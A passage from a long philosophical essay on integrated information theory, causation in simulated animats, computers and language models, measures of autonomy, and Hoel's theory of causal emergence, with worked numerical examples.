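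This removes the contrast that Albantakis's essay relies on, because neither animat now contains a unified system. Her general point could still hold for a different pair of agents. If each element occasionally gave the wrong output, the animat with mutual loops would regain its core, while a purely feedforward one would still have none.

However, a little noise may produce a different border. If the two elements that copy each other are each right 99.9% of the time, their differentiation is about 0.003 ibits, compared with 0.30 when each is right 90% of the time. At such low levels of noise, differentiation is normally smaller than the loss from any cut, so it sets the final value. It also grows with size, and ten equally reliable elements have five times as much of it as two. The search would then tend to favour the largest set that is integrated at all, even if some elements were only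 loosely connected. Under the 2022 version, such elements usually lowered a set's value. Making an animat's elements more reliable could therefore enlarge the supposed owner of its goals even if the connections stayed the same.

Mayner and colleagues look for the missing alternatives in larger-scale descriptions. They test the effect of grouping by treating two noisy AND gates as a single unit that is on only when both gates are on. Before the revision, the grouped description had more integrated information than the separate gates at an error rate of 5%. Under the revision, the separate gates have more until the error rate reaches 9.6%.

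This example starts with noise, so it doesn't show that grouping can give a deterministic system a score above zero. If both gates were perfect, the group would always stay in its current state, on or off, and would also score zero. Other groupings do leave the next state open, but only because they leave out a detail that determines it. A deterministic network is always in one detailed state, and only one future follows from that state. Mayner and colleagues used this reasoning to deny that a perfect copying unit has alternatives. If it works for the unit, it is hard to see why it wouldn't work for a group of such units.

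Fluctuations in the surroundings, which Mayner and colleagues also count, would not help the animats pass the test either. A core might have several possible states a few steps later because a block is drifting past the sensors, but then the alternatives would come from the block.

Whether this works matters for animals as well as animats. Mayner and colleagues mention quantum theories in which some small-scale events are fundamentally random, but acknowledge that physicists and philosophers still dispute this. If the world were deterministic at the smallest scale and larger scales could not supply alternatives, a thirsty dog would have no goals of its own either. Few people would draw that conclusion from a result in physics.

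### A computer that simulates four gates

Computers pose a different problem because they contain many loops. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues compare a small integrated network with a computer that simulates it exactly. The network has four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units and, like an ordinary computer, a stored program.

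The computer simulates four gates by looking up their next state in a stored table. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the gates' present state, and other registers hold their transition table, which serves as the program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several stored values, uses the present state to find the next one. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the data registers copy it. Each simulated step takes eight updates, after which the data registers hold the state the four gates would have reached. The simulation continues indefinitely.

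| | Four gates | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for one step of the simulated process | 1 | 8 |
| Unified as a whole | yes | no, φs = 0 |
| Complexes | one | 24 small ones |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | at most 6 ibits for each complex |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of ways to assess AI consciousness, reproduces the result and gives the value for the four gates. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer breaks up in this way in every state. Treating its components as larger units does not reproduce the network's causal structure either.

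The program a computer runs makes little difference to the computer's own causal structure. When the researchers replaced the four simulated gates with another network, which follows a simple rule for updating a row of cells, the causal structure of the simulated system changed considerably, but the computer's small complexes stayed simple and much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) concludes that the computer's causal structures have nothing to do with the system it simulates. A new program changes the values in some registers but leaves every gate and wire as it was. If the computer simulated the animat that has a core, the simulated animat would catch its blocks, but the computer would still be divided into small complexes.

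Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), expected something like this. They compared a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the machine, and suspected that computers would break up because each digital gate has few inputs and outputs. Having few connections can't be the full explanation, because the gates in Aaronson's expander graphs also have few wires, yet the whole network is highly integrated. A better explanation, from Marshall and colleagues, is that the computer channels its activity through a few central components. P′ can influence Q′ only through the lookup circuit, so some cuts make little difference to the system. A clock that drives the other parts but receives nothing from them would by itself reduce the integration of the whole system to zero, as the element SK did in the yeast model.

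Marshall and colleagues say the result extends to computers of any size with this design, but not to every possible machine. Neuromorphic computers have circuits that imitate the parallel organisation of nervous systems, and they lack the central bottleneck. Marshall and colleagues propose to analyse one next.

Under the 2025 revision, if the four gates are as deterministic as the computer that reproduces them, they also score zero, and the contrast between their 391.25 ibits and the computer's fragments disappears. Marshall and colleagues plan to build randomness into both the simulated system and the neuromorphic computer, because they now regard it as essential. Given the bottleneck, an ordinary computer would probably still break into fragments while a noisy version of the network stayed whole, but this has not yet been shown.

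### What functionalists can say

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of, but they don't all have to accept that the computer matches the four gates. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that the two produce the same outputs with different algorithmic structures, so a functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters can agree that the computer lacks something. The review also points out that integrated information theory allows a different material to support the same experience as long as the causal structure is the same, so the dispute is about which structure has to match.

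Kanai and Ma propose a test that is stricter than matching outputs but looser than matching every wire. A system must have its own stable internal states, and these must respond to interventions as the original's do. A table that stores only outputs fails because no part of it corresponds to B. The unrolled chain fails if the test requires a part that lasts. A machine with a physical register for each variable passes, even if people call it a simulation.

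The 117-unit computer seems to pass by this standard. If someone changes P′ between updates, the other registers respond eight updates later, exactly as the gates would have responded to a change in P. The two problem cases therefore differ in that the computer has lasting parts with no direct connections between them, while the chain has direct connections but no lasting parts.

It is debatable how much direct connections should matter. Two people who can speak only through an interpreter still influence each other. But if everyone in a building relied on the same interpreter, every conversation would end if the interpreter left, and one could reasonably say that the others were not much of a group by themselves. For goals, the first consideration seems stronger. We want a goal to last, respond to circumstances and guide action, and a register can do all of this through a lookup circuit.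 Albantakis would reply that this describes what the goal does for an observer and leaves out whom it matters to.

### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Considered as software, a standard model is feedforward within each step, meaning that signals pass through its layers in one direction only. But the model then adds the new token to the text and takes the longer text as input for the next step.

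Whether this counts as a loop depends on how we count the elements, as it did with B and its four copies. The model usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and later tokens don't change them. The process is a growing chain if every position in the text has its own elements, but a loop through the text if the layers are the same elements each time.

Even then, the loop is narrow. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens and someone replaces the returning token with a random one, the right token still arrives one time in 100,000, so the probability of the model's next state can fall by a factor of at most 100,000. Under the formula for effects, that cut makes a difference of at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 ibits, however large the model is.

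But integrated information theory evaluates the physical hardware rather than the software, so neither description settles the matter. A loop in the program does not change the chip's wiring. The same model, giving the same answers, could in principle run on one machine that forms a large complex and on another that forms only small ones. If Findlay and colleagues' result also holds for the processors that run today's models, an AI agent that plans a journey and books the tickets has no goal of its own, however persistently it pursues the task. That is an extrapolation from 117 units to chips with billions of transistors, many of which work in parallel.

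Schwitzgebel describes the theory in *AI and Consciousness* as potentially very liberal about machines, since it implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. This is compatible with the computer result if the consciousness belongs to small groups of gates inside the hardware. None of those groups would be the language model, and their causal structure would be unrelated to what the model was writing about.

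Language models often pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, but this usually doesn't help them meet the revision's demand for alternatives. Computers generally make such random choices with a deterministic procedure that starts from a stored number, so restoring that number and the rest of the machine's state would produce the same token again.

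## When an action is caused from within

A system can be unified without causing its own actions. Suppose an animat has two hidden elements that constrain each other, but its motors take their signals straight from its sensors. The hidden elements form a core that has no influence on how the animat moves. To say that the animat moved because of something inside it, one has to know what caused that particular movement.

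The transition table describes what each state could lead to. It doesn't directly identify an actual cause, which is the part of the previous state that best accounts for one event that happened. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. Engineers can record every connection in its network and every state it passes through, and still not know which features of the board led it to a certain move.

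### The cause of a single event

Albantakis and colleagues measure the strength of a candidate cause by how much more probable it becomes once we know what happened next:

strength = log₂( p(candidate cause | event) / p(candidate cause) )

For p(candidate cause), they again give every past state equal weight.

Suppose an AND gate has inputs A and B. Before we know the gate's state, each of the four combinations of inputs has probability 1/4. If the gate is on, both inputs must have been on, so the probability of that combination rises from 1/4 to 1, and its strength as a candidate cause is log₂(4) = 2 bits. The probability that A was on rises only from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit, and the same goes for B. The actual cause is the strongest candidate, so the gate is on because both inputs were on.

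Now suppose the gate is off, A was off and B was on. Three combinations could have left the gate off, each with probability 1/3, and A is off in two of them. The probability that A was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the strength is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The full combination "A off, B on" rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which also gives 0.415 bits. Ties go to the smaller candidate, so the cause is A being off. B being on has become less probable, so it is not part of the cause.

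An event can also involve several elements, such as the states of two motors. Its strength then includes only what the separate elements don't already account for. Suppose A is on and B is off, and both feed an OR gate and an AND gate. The OR gate turns on and the AND gate stays off. Given both results, two combinations of inputs are equally likely, so the one that occurred has probability 1/2. Given only that the OR gate is on, the probability that A was on is 2/3. Given only that the AND gate is off, the probability that B was off is also 2/3. The product of these separate probabilities is 4/9, so the joint event adds log₂(1/2 ÷ 4/9), or about 0.17 bits.

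People often test for a cause by asking whether the event would have happened without it. That test fails when both inputs of an AND gate, A and B, are off, since switching on either one alone would leave the gate off. An influential definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handles such cases by letting other variables change too. If B had been on, switching A on would have turned on the gate, so A counts as a cause, and so does B for the same reason. But under this definition the inputs also count as two separate causes when the gate is on, although neither could have switched it on alone. Albantakis and colleagues distinguish the two cases by allowing each event only one cause, which may have several parts. When both inputs are off, however, their account implies that one of them is the cause but doesn't determine which.

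The result depends partly on what the investigator holds fixed. In a standard example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. C is the actual cause of the death, with a strength of 0.678 bits, but A's loading still counts as having an effect, because the calculation averages over what B might have done. If the investigator treats B's not shooting as a fixed background condition, A's effect disappears.

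Noise creates a different difficulty, because it can produce events that nothing in the system caused. Suppose an element copies its input correctly nine times in ten, and the input is on. If the element comes on, the input caused this with a strength of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the element stays off, the event has no cause in the system, because it lowers the probability that the input was on. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the cause is then either something outside the system or physical noise. This is awkward for the 2025 revision of integrated information theory, under which noise can give a system its alternatives, because the system does not cause the outcome when noise produces an alternative that the system's own state made unlikely.

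### Following a movement back

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, applied this measure to animats that catch and avoid falling blocks. They evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions from the 2014 study. The baseline was the simplest task, catching size 1 blocks and avoiding size 3. The second condition was the same task with only the left sensor, and the third was a hard task, catching sizes 1 and 4 and avoiding sizes 2 and 3. Fitness reached 80% in 49 baseline populations, 48 hard-task populations and 11 one-sensor populations. For the one-sensor condition, the main comparisons use only those 11.

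One of their animats moved right at step 15 of a trial and again at step 32. At step 15, the joint state of one sensor and hidden element D caused the left motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor together with hidden elements B and C caused the right motor to turn on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The other sensor was connected to both motors but contributed nothing. At step 32 it did contribute, although the movement was the same. We could not identify this difference from the wiring or the movement alone.

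Juel and colleagues estimate how much of a movement came from inside by dividing each cause's strength equally among its elements. In the example, hidden element D gets half of the 1.415 bits, and B and C together get two thirds of the 0.415 bits. The researchers also trace causes further back by treating the joint state of all the elements that contributed to the movement as a new event and looking for its causes one step earlier. They repeat this until only sensors remain or they have gone back 15 steps.

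The two analyses gave different pictures of the hard task:

| Compared with baseline animats | Hard task | One sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of hidden elements in direct causes | lower | higher |
| Hidden elements' share of direct causes | similar | higher |
| Number of elements in direct causes | higher | lower |
| Strength of hidden elements over the whole chain | higher | higher |
| Hidden elements' share of the whole chain | not higher | higher |
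| Length and complexity of the chain | higher | higher |

Hidden elements acted less strongly on the motors in the hard task than in the baseline when only direct causes were counted, but more strongly when the whole causal chain was traced. Juel and colleagues explain that animats in the hard task have to distinguish four sizes of block with the same few movements, so each movement depends on more elements, including both sensors and hidden elements. Tracing causes back is more sensitive to memory, which both difficult conditions require.

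The researchers had expected hidden elements to contribute more in the more difficult conditions, but the evidence is mixed. A chain's strength is the sum of the strengths of its steps, so a longer chain tends to have a higher total even if no single step is stronger. The hidden elements' share of the total avoids this problem, but it rose only in the one-sensor condition. Some of that rise is expected, because a cause's strength is divided equally among its elements, which gives hidden elements a larger share when there is only one sensor.

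It is also debatable whether the earlier links in a chain cause the movement at all. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker and she saves her life by ducking, it sounds wrong to say that the boulder saved her life. Juel and colleagues leave open when the cause of a cause is itself a cause.

A long causal chain inside an animat doesn't require a core. A hidden element connected to itself can keep the chain going for many steps, because its previous state is a cause of its present state. Juel and colleagues treat everything between the sensors and motors as inside because the designers set the border there. They acknowledge that a stricter definition of an agent would require stable causal borders that the system itself defines and maintains, and actions that originate within those borders. Their measure addresses only where actions originate.

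### Measures of autonomy that come apart

If actions can have inner causes without a unified system behind them, autonomy is probably more than one thing. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) distinguishes three aspects of autonomy. Self-determination is how far a system determines its own internal states, closure is whether it forms an entity separate from its environment, and agency is how far its internal mechanisms determine its actions. She compared measures of all three on simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path.

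Symbols along the path told the agent whether to turn left or right. In the simplest condition, the meaning of the two symbols never changed. In the second, the program assigned their meanings at random on each trial, so the agent had to work out what each symbol meant and remember it. The third condition did the same with four symbols. Fifty populations evolved separately in each condition, and the final agent completed every path in 50 populations in the first condition, 31 in the second and 16 in the third. Albantakis analysed these 97 agents, each with a deterministic network of at most four hidden elements. In every condition, some networks had loops between elements and others did not, but every network had at least one element connected to itself.

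One of the measures comes from a 2008 paper by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, who defined autonomy in terms of information:

autonomy = H(system now | environment's last m states) − H(system now | system's previous state and environment's last m states)

H is entropy in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's current state given the recent history of its environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the system's previous state is also known. The difference is how much information the system's past provides about its current state beyond what the environment provides.

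Suppose a hidden element stores whether a symbol means left or right, and the two meanings are equally likely. If the last four sensor readings don't reveal the meaning, the first term is 1 bit. The element's previous state does reveal it, so the second term is 0 and the autonomy is 1 bit. But if m is large enough to include the moment when the agent learned the meaning, the first term and the autonomy both fall to 0.

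Albantakis found almost exactly this. When she used four past sensor readings in place of the full environment, she got about 1 bit in both memory conditions and about 0 in the simplest one, with little variation between agents in the same condition. She expects the 1 bit might vanish with more past readings. With a long enough history, the measure might pick up only random noise in the agent's elements. She concludes that discounting memory makes sense for some purposes, but not altogether, because memory frees an agent from depending on what is currently in front of it. That seems right for goals too. A dog that remembers where it found water yesterday got the information from outside, but the memory still helps explain why it goes there today.

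Bertschinger's measure uses the states that an agent passed through. Albantakis also calculated a causal version by imposing all possible states with equal weight. The two versions were correlated at 0.70, but the causal one varied much more between agents that had solved the same task.

| Measure | Aspect of autonomy | What it mostly reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Bertschinger's measure, from observed states | self-determination | whether the task needed memory |
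| The same measure, from imposed states | self-determination | both the task and the individual network |
| Integrated information of the complex | closure | loops between hidden elements |
| Hidden elements' share of the direct causes of actions | agency | the individual agent |

An observational measure of closure tracks how much the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. This measure hardly differed between conditions and had no clear correlation with integrated information. Albantakis points out that such measures can give nearly the same value for two independent modules as for one unified system.

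Agency, measured as the hidden elements' share of an action's direct causes, also didn't correlate with closure or any of the other autonomy measures. One agent from the simplest condition had a high share but no integrated information, and another had a low share but a moderate amount of integrated information. A third agent, from the condition with two changing symbols, scored highly on causal self-determination, closure and agency. Finding that an action has inner causes is therefore not evidence that the agent contains a unified system, and even if it does, that system may have little to do with what the agent does.

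Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may still differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a system does what it does. Her data support a more limited claim, because the agents all finished the paths but didn't necessarily behave alike. Two of the 16 successful agents in the four-symbol condition completed every path without sensing the symbols. Some of the variation within a condition could therefore come from different strategies as well as different mechanisms.

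As with the two animats, the experiment can't settle Albantakis's stronger conclusion. Causal measures depend on mechanisms by definition, so we should expect them to vary when mechanisms do. Someone who thinks autonomy is a matter of behaviour could instead measure how sensor readings relate to movements, which gives the same value for any two agents that behave identically. Albantakis prefers causal measures because observation may be unable to separate an agent's influence on itself from its environment's influence when agent and environment affect each other. That is a good reason to intervene when investigating causes, but it doesn't show that autonomy consists in having one kind of internal cause.

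### Whether only a unified system can cause anything

Albantakis's three aspects allow an agent without a core to cause its own actions. The essay *Only what exists can cause*, which she co-wrote with Giulio Tononi and others, denies this. It argues that a conscious person, and not the person's neurons, is the cause of a willed act. The argument has five premises:

1. To exist physically is to have causal power, meaning to be able both to make a difference and to undergo one.
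2. Only a complex exists for itself, and so absolutely. Rocks, computers and human bodies exist only for an observer.
3. Each unit can support only one such entity. Among overlapping candidates, the one with the most integrated information exists, so the neurons that form a large complex do not also exist in their own right.
4. Only what exists absolutely can properly cause anything.
5. A person's reasons and decisions are parts of the causal structure of a complex, and willed actions trace back to them.

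The essay concludes, "So I exist and cause—not my neurons." This "I" is only part of the animal. The essay places the complex mainly towards the back of the cerebral cortex and says that the body doesn't exist for itself. The core of an animat similarly leaves out its sensors and motors.

The second and third premises are meant to answer a well-known argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the neurons' earlier states and mechanisms are enough to bring about what the neurons do next, a decision that depends on those neurons seems to have nothing left to cause. If the decision and the neurons both cause the action, it has two causes where one would be enough. The essay accepts that an event shouldn't have such duplicate causes, but argues that the decision is the only cause because the neurons don't exist in the required sense.

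Without these premises, the causal analysis might still trace a raised hand to a large set of neurons that had been active during a decision, but this wouldn't rule out the individual neurons as causes. Even that result is a prediction, since the essay says only that one could calculate the causes of a decision in principle.

When someone in a meeting decides to ask a question and raises a hand, the causal chain begins in the large complex that corresponds to the decision. When a burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand of someone deeply asleep, the chain begins in many tiny complexes, which the essay calls "dust". On this view, only the first action has a cause that exists for itself on a large scale.

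This distinction is useful, but the fourth premise goes much further. According to the essay, when a rock rolls down a hill and dents an empty car, dust is causing dust, and the rock is a cause only from an observer's point of view. The same would apply to a thermostat that switches on a boiler, and to the path-following agent whose hidden elements contributed heavily to its movements but had no integrated information. Yet the thermostat would switch on the boiler whether or not anybody was watching. The fourth premise therefore seems false if "cause" has its ordinary meaning, and true almost by definition if "cause" means "cause as an entity that exists for itself". On that second reading, the neurons may still be causes in the ordinary sense.

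The essay tries to prevent this by separating causation from prediction. Imagine two parallel rows of dominoes that one event sets off together. Each fall in the first row predicts the next fall in both rows, but causes only the one in its own row. Similarly, one might predict a person's next brain state from the neurons without the neurons being its cause. But the comparison fails under intervention, the test the theory uses everywhere else. Knocking over a domino in the first row by hand leaves the second row standing, whereas making a neuron fire changes what the neurons connected to it do, so neurons are like dominoes in the same row. The theory even starts from the effects of manipulating individual units. The essay replies that the units are only an operational basis for working out what exists, but it is hard to see how they could serve that purpose if manipulating them had no real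 effects.

Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, raises a different objection, that the argument is either circular or assumes its conclusion. The theory begins with the certainty that experience exists, then defines physical existence as causal power, and so gives consciousness the causal power that a proof of free will was supposed to establish. He also thinks that dividing reality into what exists for itself and what exists only for an observer is a form of dualism. In his view, each brain state causes the next, and conscious states merely accompany them. If a conscious state also acts on the brain, the same action has two causes.

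The charge of circularity is largely fair. Someone who doubts that decisions cause actions has no reason to accept that only conscious entities exist absolutely and that only they can cause. The charge of double causation is weaker, because the third and fourth premises leave the action with only one proper cause. Yurchenko assumes that the brain states are causes in their own right, which the essay denies. He would need to show that this denial is wrong, and the problem with intervening on neurons is probably a better way to do so.

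Yurchenko accepts that we can often predict behaviour better from beliefs and desires than from neuroscience, but he doesn't think this makes them causes. His position resembles the physical stance that Daniel Dennett contrasted with the intentional stance, though he keeps goals as tools for prediction. The essay takes nearly the opposite view, that conscious reasons are the real causes. The measure of actual causation doesn't commit us to either extreme, since it can be used to identify causes in a pair of logic gates without settling what exists absolutely.

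In the essay's account of choice, having alternatives means consciously imagining more than one course of action, whether or not chance leaves two futures open. But chance does matter under the 2025 revision, because a fully deterministic system cannot be a complex. So, by the fourth premise, a person in a deterministic world who imagined two options, weighed them and acted on the better reason might have caused nothing.

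An account of goals does not need the fourth premise. The state that registers thirst explains why a dog walks to its bowl if it helps cause the walking and if changing it would change what the dog does. The neurons that make up the state can also be causes.

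## Whether large-scale causes add anything to small-scale ones

If a dog's thirst and the neurons behind it both cause the dog to walk to its bowl, what does the thirst contribute? Jaegwon Kim's argument about decisions, which philosophers call the exclusion problem, suggests that it contributes nothing. The argument applies to any system we can describe at both a micro level of its smallest elements and a macro level of groups of elements, states or time steps. The dog could not stop being thirsty without some change in its neurons, so whatever determines the next state of the neurons also determines whether the dog is still thirsty. If the present micro state is enough to determine the next one, the present macro state has nothing left to cause.

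The argument applies to everything above the lowest level of physics, not just to minds. It would deny causal power to neurons, for example, because they consist of molecules. The goals of animals and robots are presumably large-scale states, so if the argument is sound, a goal can be a useful description of a system but can't cause what the system does.

The essay *Only what exists can cause* answered Kim by denying that the neurons in a complex exist in their own right. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist whom Giulio Tononi advised, took the less drastic route of measuring and comparing the strength of causal relationships at the micro and macro levels. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi did this for simple systems and found that the macro level can score higher even when the micro mechanisms completely determine the macro ones.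 They called this causal emergence. In *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

### One system described in four states and in two

Their measure, effective information, is how much a system's present state, when set at random, determines its next state. One sets the system to each possible state equally often and works out how far each changes the probabilities of what comes next:

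effective information = average over present states of Σ p(next | do(present)) × log₂( p(next | do(present)) / p(next) )

The sum runs over all next states, and p(next) is the probability of a next state when the present state is picked at random. For each present state, the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure that Barbosa and colleagues later rejected in favour of their own. Effective information averages this divergence over present states, so it is a property of the whole transition table, whereas integrated information depends on the system's current state.

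Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to any of those three with probability 1/3 each, and once in state 4, it stays there. If we pick the present state at random, each next state has probability 1/4. States 1, 2 and 3 each raise the probability of three next states from 1/4 to 1/3, an increase of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. State 4 raises the probability of one next state from 1/4 to 1, an increase of 2 bits. The average over the four present states is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or 0.81 bits.

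We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single macro state. The system then has two states, the group and state 4, and each always leads to itself. If we pick between them at random, the present state raises the probability of one next state from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 bit of information. By this measure, causal relationships are stronger in the two-state description than in the four-state one, even though the four-state description includes everything in the two-state one.

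*Emergence as the conversion of information* explains such gains by splitting effective information into determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state leads reliably to one next state, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same next state, which makes it hard to infer the cause from the effect. The four-state system has no degeneracy, and its effective information at the small scale is low only because movement among the first three states is random. Grouping those states leaves that randomness out of the description.

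Grouping elements into larger units does not always raise effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2024 survey, gives the example of four on-off elements with an effective information of 1.15 bits. Treating them as two pairs raises the value to 1.55 bits under one rule for deciding when a pair counts as on, and lowers it to 0.18 bits under another.

### Where the extra information comes from

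The gain in the four-state example depends on a change in how the states are weighted. The micro calculation gives each state a weight of 1/4. The macro calculation gives the group and state 4 equal weight. Setting the system to "the group" means setting it to one of the group's three members at random, so the macro calculation's weights for the four states are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2.

If we use the macro weights at the micro level, the next states also have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. States 1, 2 and 3 each double the probabilities of three next states, and state 4 doubles its own. Each state is then worth 1 bit, so the micro value is 1 bit, the same as the macro value. If we instead keep equal weights for the four states and give the group its members' combined weight of 3/4, both levels have 0.81 bits.

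This holds beyond the example. According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, summarising a signal can't add information to it. A macro state is a summary of a micro state, so when both levels receive the same interventions, the macro level can carry as much information as the micro level but no more. Over a single step, sorting states into groups of equal size therefore can't raise effective information, because weighting the groups equally then also weights the states equally.

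Scott Aaronson raised the objection in a blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017). His example is a system with eight states, in which the first seven all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. The micro level has about 0.54 bits of effective information, while a two-state description that groups the first seven states has 1 bit. Nothing in this system is random, so the low micro value comes entirely from degeneracy. Aaronson calls the difference a normalisation issue and points out that anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to. He accepts that higher-level causes exist. He says that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that this is compatible with physics fixing the behaviour of every particle in the nose.

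In *A primer on causal emergence*, published on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Hoel (2025) gives a more specific defence of using different weights at each level in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He argues that if macro interventions had to inherit their weights from the micro level, we could not work out how strongly a light switch affects a bulb without considering the atoms in each. Scientists who test switches treat "on" and "off" as two options, however many arrangements of atoms correspond to each.

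That is a good reason to weight the macro states equally when studying the macro level by itself. It doesn't justify comparing the two levels, because a difference between their values can't be credited to the levels if the interventions also differed. Hoel likens grouping to the codes engineers use to send messages reliably over a noisy line. The analogy is apt, but it also supports Aaronson, because every coded message is still a series of ordinary signals on the line, even though a good code improves how a sender uses it.

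### Groups whose members behave differently

Other objections concern which states the measure groups together. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) compare some of the groups in Hoel's 2017 development of the theory to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid. If the two affect heart disease differently, raising someone's total cholesterol has no definite effect, because the result depends on their proportions. Hoel's procedure gets a definite answer by always assuming equal proportions. Under the same procedure, setting a room to a certain temperature would mean averaging over every arrangement of air molecules with that temperature, including very uneven ones that behave nothing like the air in an ordinary room.

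Eberhardt and Lee prefer groups whose members differ only in ways that don't matter for the effect. They also think we should group causes and effects separately, whereas effective information always uses the same grouping for both. Predicting exactly where a football will enter the goal requires a precise description of the kick, but a much coarser description is enough to predict whether the ball will go left or right.

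They also object that the best grouping can depend on how often someone observes the system. In one three-state example, states 1 and 2 each stay put with probability 0.8 and otherwise change into each other, while state 3 always stays put. Over one step, the full description has 1.10 bits of effective information, more than the 1 bit obtained by grouping states 1 and 2. Over two steps, a system that starts in state 1 or 2 ends in the same state only 68% of the time. The full description then has 0.98 bits, less than the 1 bit obtained by grouping. This is a serious problem for a theory of a system's own causal structure, because the system has not changed.

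The grouping with the most effective information shows how much a system's present could determine its future if its states occurred with suitable frequencies, which may differ from how much the present actually determines it. Engineers can choose the signals they send, but a natural system may not visit its states in the proportions the calculation assumes. Hoel had suggested that nature might supply inputs in those proportions. Aaronson answered that unknown influences could equally supply inputs in many other proportions.

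Eberhardt and Lee take no position on whether the theory concerns reality or only an investigator's model of it. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst concluded in 2021 that effective information supports causal emergence only in an epistemic sense, meaning that it describes what investigators learn from their interventions. This interpretation suits the four-state example. Someone who can choose only between the group and state 4 knows exactly what will follow because they have stopped asking which member of the group comes next. If Dewhurst is right, causal emergence helps explain why people use goals to understand behaviour, but it does not give the goals a causal role of their own.

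### A second version of causal emergence

Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which appeared in revised form as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), makes two main changes. It no longer relies on effective information, and it no longer looks for a single best level. In place of effective information it uses two quantities:

sufficiency = p(effect | cause)

necessity = 1 − p(effect | some other cause)

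A cause is fully sufficient if the effect always follows it, and fully necessary if nothing else could have produced the effect. Hoel adds the cause's degrees of sufficiency and necessity, subtracts 1, and averages the result over all the transitions a system can make, weighted by how often they occur. This gives the average difference a cause makes to the probability of its effect.

In the four-state system, state 1 leads back to state 1 with probability 1/3. If the system had been in one of the other three states, picked at random, the probability would have been 2/9, so state 1 makes a difference of 1/9. State 4 makes a difference of 1. The first kind of transition happens three quarters of the time, so the average difference is 3/4 × 1/9 + 1/4 × 1, or 1/3. In the two-state description, the average difference is 1.

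This gain doesn't depend on giving the two levels different weights:

| Weights used at both levels | Information, micro | Information, macro | Average difference made, micro | Average difference made, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for the four states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.33 | 1 |
| Equal for the group and state 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.60 | 1 |

Hoel also offers a version in bits, which divides effective information by the maximum for that number of states. The first theory could not detect emergence in a system that has eight states in two groups of four and moves at random within its current group, because effective information is 1 bit at both levels. In the new version, the micro level scores 1/3, since eight states could carry 3 bits, and the macro level scores 1.

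So the new theory escapes Aaronson's specific objection. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, argue that the result also doesn't depend on using one particular measure. They compared more than a dozen measures of causation from fields such as philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found instances of causal emergence with all of them. Effective information was the most conservative. But they also show that nearly all these measures combine sufficiency and necessity in some way. A grouping that raises both will therefore usually raise every measure. The agreement is good evidence that people have similar ideas of causal strength, but weaker evidence that macro states have causal influence beyond that of micro states.

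Part of the gain arises because it is easier to guarantee that the system will stay somewhere in the group than that it will land in a particular state. We can remove this advantage by using the same effect for both causes, namely that the system stays in the group. State 1 is fully sufficient for this effect, but its necessity is only 1/3, because two of the three other states would have had the same result. The group is fully sufficient and fully necessary.

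The macro cause, then, adds necessity. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The reading depended on the temperature but not on the exact positions of the air molecules, since countless other arrangements would have produced it. Daniel Dennett's stockbroker is a similar case, because many different finger movements would have placed the same order. If a dog's thirst could have taken many slightly different forms in its neurons, and all of them would have sent the dog to the bowl, then the thirst is a better answer to what made the difference than the exact pattern of firing.

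This partly answers Kim by showing that a macro state can be the right cause to name even if the micro level fixes everything that happens. But the group of states 1, 2 and 3 is nothing more than those three states, and putting the system into the group always means putting it into one of them. So this answer gives goals no causal power beyond that of the neurons, though goals can probably explain behaviour without it.

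Hoel goes further and assigns each level its own share of a system's causation. The first theory implied that the level with the most effective information excluded all the others, even the micro level, and he now finds that implication counterintuitive. In the new theory, he follows a path of successively coarser groupings and assigns each one the causation it adds. In the four-state system, the micro level has 0.33, grouping states 1 and 2 adds 0.19, and including state 3 adds 0.48. Hoel calls a system more complex if the gains are spread more evenly over the levels. He compares two eight-state systems that both end up as two groups of four. The one with intermediate structure has an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits, and the other has 1.67.

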